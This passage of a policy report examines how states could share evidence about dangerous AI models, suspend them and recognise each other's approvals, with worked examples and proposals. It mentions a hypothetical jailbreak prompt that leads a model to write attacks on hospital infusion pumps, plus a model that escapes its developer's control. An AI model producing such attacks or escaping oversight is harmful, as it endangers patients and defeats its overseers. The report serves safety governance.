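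Even a correct rule would produce many false alarms. If officials suspended ten models, each with just over a 10% chance of being unsafe, about nine would turn out to be safe. These false alarms give some support to Anthropic's complaint that frequent recalls would stop new models from being released, but the complaint is mainly an argument for keeping suspensions short and limiting the losses they cause.

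#### Harm that nobody can undo

The basic calculation leaves out harm that continues after the suspension. At a probability of 8%, it implies that the model should stay on, because leaving it on has an expected loss of 4 units a day and suspending it loses 5. But suppose one day is enough for someone to obtain a pathogen design that does damage for ten days whatever regulators do. The expected loss from that day is then 40 units, and waiting for better evidence is a bad mistake.

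Gomez and colleagues draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision made under uncertainty has a hidden disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to decide differently after learning more. Officials can restore a suspended model, but nobody can take back a published pathogen design. The researchers therefore want officials to start from the worst estimate that the first reports support and lower it as they learn more.

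Officials also ask four questions about recovery: whether they can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control of the system, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover what it lost. They may know within hours whether they have contained a poisoned training set, but could need years to find out whether people trust the news again.

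This approach is sensible for pathogens but risky as a general rule, because people can imagine almost any capable model causing an irreversible disaster. Suspending a model can also do permanent harm, for instance if a patient's tumour goes unnoticed because her hospital has lost the model that sorts its referrals. Officials should consider the worst credible outcome both of suspending a model and of leaving it in use.

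The calculation also includes losses and benefits to everyone, while a government acting alone may count only those to its own citizens. If foreigners bear 4 of the 5 units of loss from suspension, such a government counts only one fifth of the loss. If most of the danger falls on foreigners, it may leave the model on for too long. Foreign officials therefore need to see the reasoning as well as the decision.

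### An evidence file for other states

Governments already have a common starting point for describing AI incidents. In 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework with 29 fields, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what kind of system was involved. If Brazil and South Korea both use these fields, an official in one country can compare the other's report with her own records without working out what its categories mean.

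An incident report isn't enough to justify a recall. The OECD distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could, and the most useful recalls would respond to hazards. A government that receives a warning also needs to know whether it can reproduce the finding and what the sender wants it to do.

Suppose South Korea's institute finds that a particular prompt makes a hosted American model write working attacks on the software in hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. The institute could send other governments a two-page file with the test report attached.

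| Entry | What South Korea might write |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, with the filters and system prompt in force on 3 and 4 March |
| Reproducible finding | The model wrote a working attack in 31 of 40 attempts; Britain's institute repeated the test and counted 27 of 40 |
| Comparison with available models | Five other models, two of them open-weight, succeeded at most once in 40 attempts |
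| Affected countries | Hospitals in at least 14 countries use these pumps |
| Proposed action | The developer blocks such requests worldwide within 48 hours, or suspends the model; hospitals disconnect the pumps from the internet |
| Confidence | High that the finding is real, medium that an attacker could reach a pump in a working hospital |
| Review date | 12 March, or earlier if the pumps' maker fixes the flaw |

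The affected countries are those where hospitals use the pumps, whether or not the model is available there, because the attacker could be in another country.

The entry on confidence gives two judgements separately, because testers may be almost certain that the model can write the attack but quite unsure whether it would work outside a laboratory. If a single word such as "likely" covered both, a government that doubted the prediction might also reject a solid finding. The comparison shows that other models on the market offer much less help, so suspending this one would do some good if both judgements are right.

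A government could prepare most of this within a few days if its testers had access to the model. In an emergency it could send the file with gaps and label the measure provisional, as Article 5.7 allows for food and plants. It would then have to fill the gaps by the review date.

### Keeping the method secret

The jailbreak prompt is both the most convincing and the most dangerous part of the file. Other governments need it to reproduce the finding, but anyone who receives it could leak it. A leak would raise the jailbreak's discoverability score on Anthropic's scale, so warning other governments could increase the danger.

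South Korea could publish a short notice naming the model, the type of danger and what hospitals should do, and send the prompt only to the developer and a few trusted institutes. A government outside that group could send an expert to watch the test in Seoul, as American inspectors watched European ones at work. Britain's repetition of the test also helps, because a government that can't see the evidence still knows that two institutes got similar results.

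There is much less reason to keep the standard for acting secret, because publishing it wouldn't tell attackers how to get past anyone's safeguards. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). If the United States asked Japan to help suspend a model under that framework, Japan couldn't check whether the model had failed or whether American officials would treat a rival company's model the same way.

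### The developer's reply

Developers should get a chance to respond, because they often have the best information. When Gomez and colleagues analyzed their ten incidents, they most consistently lacked data that developers held, such as conversation records and internal safety assessments. A developer might show that the testers used an outdated version, that a filter already blocks the prompt, or that nobody else has tried it.

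The developer's reply shouldn't delay an urgent suspension, but it should come soon afterwards, perhaps within two days. To respond, the developer would need to see the actual finding. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence about Fable 5, which is hard to answer with a test. In return, the developer should hand over the logs that support its case, so officials don't have to take its word for who has used the jailbreak. The other governments should receive the reply with the evidence file.

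The developer's competitors may also want to reply if a file compares their models with the developer's. They would welcome a finding that their models can't write the attack. If the file reports that five other models can write it, the finding could lead to five more suspensions. Officials should repeat these comparisons before relying on them.

### Returning to service

A government that suspends a model should set the conditions for its return at the same time or within a few days. The developer then knows what to fix, and users abroad can estimate how long they will need a substitute. In the infusion pump case, the conditions might be that the original prompt no longer works, that outside testers can't get the same help after trying a reasonable number of new prompts, and that the developer will watch for further attempts.

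Testing new prompts matters more than testing the original one. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks Amazon's technique almost every time, but a determined attacker would try something else. Testers should also count how many harmless requests a new filter blocks, because a model that refuses to discuss infusion pumps is of little use to the engineers who repair them.

The conditions for lifting a suspension should concern only the danger that led to it. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also made promises to the US government about future models and joint research. These may be good ideas, but none of them made the bypass less dangerous. If governments can get such promises in exchange for lifting a suspension, other states will reasonably wonder whether the next suspension is about safety.

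The suspension should end automatically if the government has found nothing new by the review date. This puts the burden of proof on the officials who want to keep the model off and gives them a reason to finish their tests on time. For the gravest dangers, such as help with a pathogen, states might agree to one extension while testing continues, but the government should have to show the other states what it has done since the first notice.

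## What international arrangements have been proposed?

A government that receives a warning about an AI model from abroad is free to ignore it. Researchers have proposed several arrangements that would bind states more firmly, but most of them concern overseeing models before release. The proposals contain much less about withdrawing a dangerous model from use.

### Certifying states instead of companies

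In the most detailed plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how states regulate frontier models and certify the states that meet them. It would not certify companies or models, and it would not cover military AI.

To earn a certificate, a state might have to license large training projects, the companies that run them, and large data centres. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed AI companies and report frontier training. The plan's example threshold for licensing a model is 10²⁴ computing operations used in training, which its designers expected to adjust over time. That threshold already looks low, since the one in South Korea's law is a hundred times higher.

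Certified states would enforce the standards through trade. If Vietnam let a company train a frontier model without meeting the standards, certified states would ban imports of products that depend on the model, and could also stop selling Vietnam advanced chips. The ban would cover a Vietnamese security camera that runs the model, and also a Thai car whose maker used the model to design the brakes.

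In a stronger version of the plan, a state could keep its certificate only if its own law contained these bans. Normally, each member of an agreement hopes that the others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Here, the bans would apply by default, and members would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing them. However, this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

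Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members would recognise each other's regulators. Japan's certificate would keep Japanese AI eligible for import into Canada, but nothing in the plan would stop Canada from testing it again. Trager and colleagues mention the stricter certification schemes of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which forbid countries to repeat each other's tests, but they don't propose that rule for AI.

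### What aviation, shipping and banking show

The plan borrows from three bodies that audit governments and leave the punishment to other governments. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that examines how each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. States also get help, as when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train officials after an audit there in 2016.

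The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that breaks key rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether a country has the required laws and whether they work in practice. It puts countries that do poorly on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there.

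Trager and colleagues cite two trends as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when ICAO's founding treaty was signed, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

The aviation figure is weak evidence about the effect of audits, because aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years. The other figure shows that countries adopted the rules, but the plan's designers concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. The record does support the narrower claim that many states will change their laws to keep access to foreign markets. Such willingness would be useful for AI, because few governments have the power to suspend a model.

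An AI model is also much harder to turn away than an aircraft. A customs officer looking at a Thai car can't see which AI model helped to design the brakes. Certified timber similarly looks like any other timber, so certifiers track it through every company that handles it. Companies would need to keep comparable records of the AI models they use. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

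### Objections to the plan

Governments with leading AI companies will worry that international inspectors could learn those companies' secrets and pass them to rivals. The plan would therefore keep international inspectors out of the companies. American officials would examine American developers, and the international body would examine those officials.

Some secrets could still leak through the standards themselves. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the organisation would need to know about it to set sensible thresholds, and that knowledge would be valuable to competitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, shows secret intelligence from its members to very few staff. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is necessary. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the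 problem but not remove it.

Another difficulty is that the United States and China are competing to build the best AI, whereas the nuclear powers shared the goal of stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The plan would give the most advanced AI states a larger say, much as the IAEA reserves board seats for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. It could also start with a small group of friendly states. They would share information more readily, but the countries left out would have less reason to respect the group's standards.

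Smaller countries may be unable to afford a regulator good enough to earn a certificate. The organisation would offer to monitor companies for them, and the state would impose any penalties.

Trager and colleagues think that well-designed trade controls based on international standards would probably be allowed under WTO rules. When a restriction is meant to protect life or health, WTO adjudicators ask how much it achieves and whether a milder one was reasonably available. The claim is plausible for chips but harder to believe for the Thai car, because the importing country could test the brakes instead.

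The plan has no good way to handle a case like the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a respected regulator was wrong about one product. An international body might well have certified American aviation oversight in March 2019, but the certificate would have given other countries no information about the aircraft's software. Withdrawing it over one fault would have been far too harsh, and the plan has no milder measure, such as an alert system or a recall procedure.

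Its members could add both by requiring every certified state to answer foreign warnings within a day and to have the power to suspend a model. The United States would not qualify today because it has no general power to do so.

### Three places to write the standards

States need common standards, whatever they decide to recognise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares and rates three groups in which AI safety institutes could write these standards.

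| Group | Keeps up with AI | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states, such as the United States, Japan and EU members | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the like-minded states | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The formal standards bodies, ISO and the IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical interfaces |

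The ratings are judgements, but the reasons for them are sound. The joint AI committee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC had 39 participating members in August 2024, so its standards have influence in countries that a group of rich democracies would leave out. However, the two bodies typically revise a standard only every five years, and they sell most of their standards instead of publishing them freely. Many of the committee's members are general standards organisations with little deep knowledge of AI. The institutes could advise them, or write a standard together and submit it to the committee later.

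The group that includes China matters most for recalls, because the United States and China could order worldwide shutdowns. The paper suggests that the two countries start by planning how to respond to and recover from incidents, which would also build some trust between them. China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, so the talks could begin with one institution from each country.

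So far, the institutes have mostly worked with like-minded countries. Their network, which China hasn't joined, has set no safety thresholds. Even a complete set of standards would only make it easier to write agreements on accepting foreign tests and acting on foreign warnings, without obliging any state to do either.

### An inspection agency backed by chip controls

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency that would check companies and data centres as well as governments. It would grow in five phases:

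1. National institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and methods, and perhaps specialise.
3. Governments turn the best practice into common safeguards at international AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies and states keep to the safeguards, at first by comparing published documents with outside findings.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

A separate treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would enforce the safeguards. Its members would sell advanced AI chips only to states that comply. Belfield thinks this could work because a handful of companies control the supply and because chips go out of date quickly, so a country cut off from new ones soon falls behind. A register of who owns the chips could start with reports from just six companies. The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of the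 newest chips, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken it.

Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades. The IAEA did not agree on its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Parts of the early phases already exist, since the institutes run tests and have a network. The third phase has been slower. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds.

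Chip controls would be a poor way to recall a model, because a state that has lost the right to buy new chips can keep running a dangerous model on its old ones. One technical option Belfield suggests, as a defence against smuggling, is a chip that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without it. Governments could stop a model faster this way, but they would also stop everything else running on the same chips.

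### Agreements between regulators

Two regulators could also make an agreement directly with each other. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) proposes mutual recognition agreements under which a system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline for safety and ethics. The regions would also recognise each other's data protection rules and report AI failures to a common system.

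The same paper suggests conditional licences. A system could stay on the market only while its safety record, measured in incidents per 10 million user interactions, was good enough. A regulator could suspend or change the licence if the record got worse. Developers of risky systems would also post a bond to pay for repairing any harm they caused. Such a bond could help pay for a recall, for instance by compensating hospitals that had to hire extra staff.

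This is the only academic plan that contains both recognition and suspension, but it is just an outline and doesn't connect the two, so it is unclear whether a suspension in Europe would also apply in Asia. An incident rate would catch a chatbot that often gives bad medical advice but miss a model that helps one user in a billion to make a pathogen, because that model's rate would be very low. The paper gives the example of American regulators accepting approvals under the EU AI Act, but the United States has no comparable approval to offer in return.

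Companies have made narrower proposals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor suggesting that the state accept adherence to the EU's code of practice, or an agreement with the federal testing institute, as a way of complying with state rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites the letter as an example of industry pressure for harmonised rules. Such an arrangement would not need a treaty, but California would have to rely on the EU to notice when a company breaks the code.

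### Certificates as the link between national rules

Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charitable arm funded, doubt that states will ever agree on one set of AI rules. They propose instead a small common core of standards, to which each country could add its own priorities, with certification as the "unifying layer" between national systems. A company would get two certificates based on the same standard, one for how it manages AI and one for the product itself. Existing networks of accreditation bodies would extend their mutual recognition to both certificates.

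The product certificate is the important addition because it would cover the model itself. To encourage companies to get certified, governments could favour certified systems when buying AI. Standards bodies would aim to publish technical reports within 18 months of a proposal to keep up with the technology.

The plan is politically realistic because regulators could keep their own laws and still use the same certificates as evidence. But the product certificate would need pass marks, which don't yet exist for frontier models, and a company could replace its model several times in eighteen months.

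Certification bodies in other industries can suspend a certificate when a product is found faulty. Suspending an AI model's certificate wouldn't switch the model off, but buyers could commit in their contracts to stop using any system that loses its certificate. Faveri and colleagues don't discuss recall.

| Plan | What states would recognise | Who checks | What triggers joint action | Enforcement |
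|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified states | Each other's regulatory systems | An international body audits governments | A state fails to meet the standards | Import bans and chip controls |
| Standards from safety institutes | Common standards, with no duty to accept results | Left to each country | Not specified | Voluntary unless national law adopts them |
| AI agency and chip treaty | Compliance with common safeguards | National institutes, later international inspectors | A state doesn't comply | No advanced chips |
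| Agreements between regulators | Each other's certificates | The regulator that certifies the system | Not specified; a poor safety record can cost a system its licence | Conditional licences and bonds |
| Accredited certification | Certificates from accredited bodies | Private auditors, under accreditation bodies | Not specified | Government purchasing and customer demand |

### What governments have put forward

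On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

That list includes neither mutual recognition nor recall. But disclosure and independent checks would help with both, and the G20 includes China as well as the United States. Britain's position would be stronger if it required such checks at home, where companies can still decline to give its institute their models.

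China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it suggested basing in Shanghai. The plan calls for systems for testing AI risks, information sharing between countries about safety threats, and work on emergency responses. These measures come closer to an alert network than anything in the British list. But the plan is a statement of aims, with no procedure for accepting foreign test results or taking a model out of use.

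The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue's subjects include making countries' approaches to AI governance compatible. That could cover mutual recognition, but the founding resolution doesn't mention mutual recognition or recall. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so it can't require a government to accept another country's safety tests or to stop a model from being used.

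Belfield reports that France's national AI commission had earlier recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors examine them. Binding audit standards would make foreign audits much easier to trust, but they wouldn't by themselves remove a dangerous model from use.

### A minimal arrangement, day by day

A small group of states could start without a new world organisation by agreeing on five things: a common format for test reports, a contact point in each country staffed at all hours, three grades of alert, provisional suspensions that end on a fixed date unless a government renews them, and a yearly joint exercise. The test reports and exercises would build on the institutes' existing joint work, in line with the World Internet Conference study's advice to evaluate models jointly before recognising results. The contact points and graded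 alerts would copy those that medicine regulators use, and officials could choose the grade using the escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues.

In this invented example, the members are Brazil, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States, and each can legally tell its hospitals to stop using an AI system. Hospitals in all six use software that relies on a hosted American model to copy prescriptions into medication charts. Brazilians, French and Germans write 2.5 mg as "2,5 mg". After an update one Thursday, the model sometimes drops the comma and writes "25 mg".

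| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | A pharmacist in Recife spots a tenfold overdose on a chart before anyone gives the drug. Brazilian testers try 200 made-up prescriptions and find 18 such errors. That evening Brazil sends the developer and all members a middle-grade alert with its test report. |
| 2 | French testers find 21 errors in 200. British testers, who use decimal points, find none. A hospital in Lyon reports that an overdose has harmed a patient, and France raises the alert to the top grade. Brazil, France and Germany suspend the model's use for prescriptions for 14 days. Britain, Japan and the United States only warn their hospitals. |
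| 3 | The developer traces the fault to the update and offers hospitals the previous version. |
| 4 | Brazil and France each test the previous version on 3,000 prescriptions, find no errors, and allow hospitals to use it. Germany accepts the French result. Hospitals begin checking every chart made since the update. |
| 9 | The developer submits a corrected version. France finds four errors in 3,000 prescriptions and rejects it. |
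| 14 | A second correction passes in Brazil and France. |
| 15 | The three governments lift the suspension, a day before it would have ended automatically. |
| 30 | Members compare how many charts their hospitals have checked, and add decimal commas to their common tests. |

Germany can skip a test on day 4 because the French report shows how the testers wrote the numbers. It could not have relied on the British report, which was accurate but had no information about commas.

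The testers also need far more prescriptions to clear a version than to show that it is faulty. If the previous version made an error in 1% of prescriptions, testers who checked 200 would still find no errors about 13% of the time. With 3,000 prescriptions, they would miss even an error rate of one in 1,000 only about 5% of the time. A computer can generate and check the prescriptions, so the larger test need not take much longer.

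Joint exercises would mostly uncover mundane problems, which are better found before a patient gets the wrong dose. For example, officials might discover that the Japanese contact point can't open an encrypted test report, or that nobody in Berlin is allowed to order a suspension on a Sunday.

This case is fairly easy because the developer cooperates and still has the old version. If the developer refused, Brazil, France and Germany could still protect patients by stopping their hospitals from using the model. That wouldn't be enough if the fault let criminals abroad use the model to break into hospital computers. The members could prepare for such a fault by requiring a developer's home government to act on a top-grade alert within 24 hours or explain in writing why it won't.

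## Why might states refuse to recognise or recall?

The six governments in the prescription example had no secrets to protect and no national company at risk, and they agreed on what had gone wrong. In real disputes about frontier models, all three will seldom be true.

### Secrets and strategic assets

When a government learns that an AI model can break into widely used software, it can warn other countries or keep quiet. The model threatens its own hospitals, but its spies may also find it useful. The United States has faced this choice with ordinary software flaws. Its National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. Somebody stole the agency's tool, which appeared online in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt about a third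 of the health service trusts in England. If the United States kept the Windows flaw from Britain's hospitals, other countries can't expect to hear about every dangerous ability that its testers find in a model.

China has started to treat AI models themselves as assets to protect. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using one through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence.

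If Brazil's testers wanted to examine a restricted Chinese model, they could send it prompts over the internet like any customer. But the developer might need an export licence to give them a copy to run on their own computers with the safeguards off. China's rules could therefore limit Brazil to the less informative test. They could also slow a recall, if the developer needed another licence to send a corrected version to customers' servers.

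The controls might, however, make some recalls easier. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day China published the draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. If the register records who received each model, China would know whom to warn about a fault. Safety is also part of the controls' official purpose, since the commerce ministry cited systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

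#### When the ability to recall is the risk

An American court ruling suggests defence ministries will be especially hard to persuade. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its systems as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

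According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the case was decided under a 2018 law about the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions don't matter. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such a change. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its terms.

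The ruling covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain, and in August a judge in California had set aside a similar designation under a narrower law. Bot Mutiny notes that both rulings could face years of appeals. But the majority's reasoning poses a problem for recalls. Recalling a hosted model depends on the developer's ability to change or stop it, and the court accepted that this ability can itself be a security risk. A French defence ministry that thought the same way would have even more reason to worry about an American model, because Washington can order the developer to switch it off. The ministry would want a copy that nobody abroad could change or switch off, which would also prevent a recall from abroad.

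States can avoid much of this conflict by leaving military systems out of any agreement, as Trager and colleagues propose. If a model proved faulty, hospitals would stop using it, but the defence ministry could keep its copy at its own risk.

#### Warnings between rivals

Rivals may also agree to warn each other even when they won't share evidence. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after their presidents met in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that they plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. China could use the channel to warn that one of its models had escaped its developer's control without revealing anything about how the model works.

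The US-China channel for AI warnings is still mostly a promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. But as of 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Even routine messages would help, because an official is more likely to believe a warning if she already knows the sender.

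### Recognition as a trade weapon

The United States and China are already in dispute over whose laboratories may test phones, cameras and computers. Until 2015, the US Federal Communications Commission accepted tests only from laboratories in the United States and in countries that had mutual recognition agreements with it, according to FCC (2026). The commission then began accepting tests from laboratories in other countries. By 2025, laboratories in China were testing 82% of devices and American ones about 4%, according to figures from the commission's chair in *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

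The commission has since reversed course. In 2025 it barred laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. On 29 October 2026 it voted to stop recognising, from December 2028, any laboratory in China or in other economies that don't give American laboratories the same treatment. The chair argued that these laboratories see confidential details of products months before launch, and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through.

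China had retaliated before that vote. On 5 August it stopped US-based certification bodies from doing follow-up factory inspections under its compulsory safety scheme, which covers 106 types of product (Xinhua's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies* (2026)). It also banned an American testing company from doing business in China because the company had worked with the commission. Wu and Leung (2026), in *'No choice but to take necessary countermeasures'*, describe these steps as part of a response to several American measures, including those on drones and forced labour. The inspectors therefore seem to have lost their role because of a wider dispute rather than bad work.

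China and the United States each have an argument that outsiders can't easily dismiss. China's commerce ministry accused the US Federal Communications Commission of having "overstretched the concept of national security" (MOFCOM, 2026). Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports that the ministry later said it had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and received a negative response. If so, the United States is penalising China for lacking an agreement that the United States itself declined to negotiate. But the American worry about secrets is reasonable, and it would be stronger for AI, because a thorough tester may need a model's weights or a version without safeguards.

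A recall of an AI model would raise the same suspicions with more money at stake. If the United States asked its allies to stop using a Chinese model, many customers would move to American companies. A government can also help a national company by approving its model too easily or by being slow to stop it, as the American regulator was with the Boeing 737 MAX.

#### Why the developers' governments are also the judges

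To judge a frontier model, a government needs skilled testers, a lot of computing power, access to the model without its safeguards, and ideally legal power over the company. These are easiest to get where the developers are. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a company usually shows an unreleased model to its own government before foreign governments. The United States and China are therefore in the best position to judge frontier models, but they also have the most to lose if they find their own models unsafe. The American testing institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

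Britain is a partial exception. Shamir (2026) notes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that AI testing capacity is concentrated there. Although Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, the biggest developers are foreign, so Britain has less reason than the United States to be lenient with them. However, it can't make them hand over a model.

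States could make favouritism easier to detect by requiring any government that requests a recall to run the same test on its own companies' models and share both results. A request to withdraw a Chinese model because it can write cyberattacks would be much more persuasive if the leading American models had failed to write them than if nobody had tested those models. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade similarly forbids members to apply stricter technical regulations to imports than to comparable domestic products. A tester from a country with no frontier developer, such as Kenya, could watch both tests.

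### Approved for what?

Even an honest approval may not cover the risk that matters to another state. Oweke describes European border and asylum systems that use AI to judge whether people are telling the truth, which could send refugees back to persecution. An American evaluator who checks whether models can help make weapons would probably clear such a system within minutes, and correctly, but a judge in Athens needs to know how often it wrongly flags genuine refugees as lying.

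A chatbot could satisfy California's law, which is mainly about catastrophes, and still violate EU rights by discriminating against loan applicants in Spain. A chatbot could also satisfy China by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but most democracies would consider that refusal a defect.

Sometimes a state has no foreign approval to recognise. Oweke contrasts Brazil's draft AI law, which takes a risk-based approach, with Singapore's voluntary frameworks and testing tools. If the draft becomes law, a Singaporean company may have good test results to show Brazil but no government decision for Brazil to recognise.

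Differences in states' aims matter less for a recall request if the request names a specific harm. Japan can agree that a model gives patients the wrong dose without sharing Germany's views on privacy. But if China asked Japan to withdraw a model for insulting the Communist Party, Japan would refuse. An agreement that lets any member demand a recall for any breach of its own law would probably collapse the first time a member made a request like this.

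#### Could states start with biology and cyber?

States could get around these differences by recognising only tests for dangers that every government fears, such as help with making a pathogen or attacking computers. This would leave out political speech, discrimination and privacy. Testers can also measure some of the dangerous abilities fairly objectively, for example by checking whether an attack on a practice server works.

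Biological risks are a more promising basis for agreement than cyber risks. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans biological weapons entirely. No comparable treaty bans cyberattacks, and several governments with advanced AI carry them out. Within one government, a health ministry may see a model that finds unknown software flaws as a danger, while an intelligence agency sees it as an asset.

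Even on biology, where governments agree about the danger, they haven't been willing to let foreigners inspect their facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. After years of negotiations to create one, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections could expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. AI companies and their governments could make the same argument against foreign testers.

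States could avoid much of this problem with a modest agreement to act on each other's evidence that a model is dangerous, without having to accept reports that a model is safe. If South Korea showed that a model gives expert help with a pathogen, Canada would check the finding and restrict the model in the meantime. If South Korea found no such help, Canada wouldn't have to do anything. This would do little to reduce duplicated testing, but it would cover the cases where a slow response could kill the most people. It would not cover ordinary faults, such as the dropped decimal commas.

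### Shopping for the easiest regulator

If approval in one country counts in every other, companies have a reason to seek it from the most lenient regulator. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this in Europe, where one certificate lets a company sell a medical device throughout the EU. They invented a hip implant with faults similar to those of a recalled implant and took it to several certification bodies. One in Slovakia was willing to approve it.

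Shopping around for a lenient tester would be even easier with a hosted model, because the company wouldn't have to move its staff or servers, only give another tester an account. That tester could look for jailbreaks for two days instead of a month and truthfully report that it found none.

After scandals over faulty medical devices, the EU sent experts from other countries and the Commission to help assess the bodies that certify devices. Some of these bodies lost their authority to certify or gave it up. AI safety institutes could review each other in a similar way, and publish how many of them find a weakness planted in a test model.

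Another remedy is to let other regulators overrule the lead one. Under European data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads the case. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. In its case against WhatsApp, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Its counterparts objected, and in 2021 the European board of regulators made it reconsider. The final fine was €225 million, but the case had taken almost three years. A state that recognises foreign approvals of AI models would therefore also need the right to suspend a model on its own while regulators resolve their disagreement.

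### Countries that can't test for themselves

Recognition could give a country like Rwanda test results that it couldn't afford to produce itself, but other countries would choose the test questions. Richer members might set a failure limit using English and Japanese prompts, and Rwanda would have little evidence to argue that the limit is wrong for Kinyarwanda.

A binding recall could also hurt Rwanda more than the countries that voted for it. If a model that reads chest X-rays is recalled for making too many mistakes, a hospital in Paris can give the work back to its radiologists. A rural clinic in Rwanda may have no radiologist, and a mediocre model could be better for its patients than none.

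Poorer countries have a better arrangement for medicines. Once the World Health Organization has assessed a drug, regulators in dozens of countries can receive its confidential reports, and each aims to decide for itself within 90 days whether to allow the drug. AI safety institutes could similarly give a country such as Rwanda the full test report and the chance to ask questions, without requiring it to approve or withdraw any system. Rwanda would still depend on others to decide which models to test, so it should also have a vote on that.

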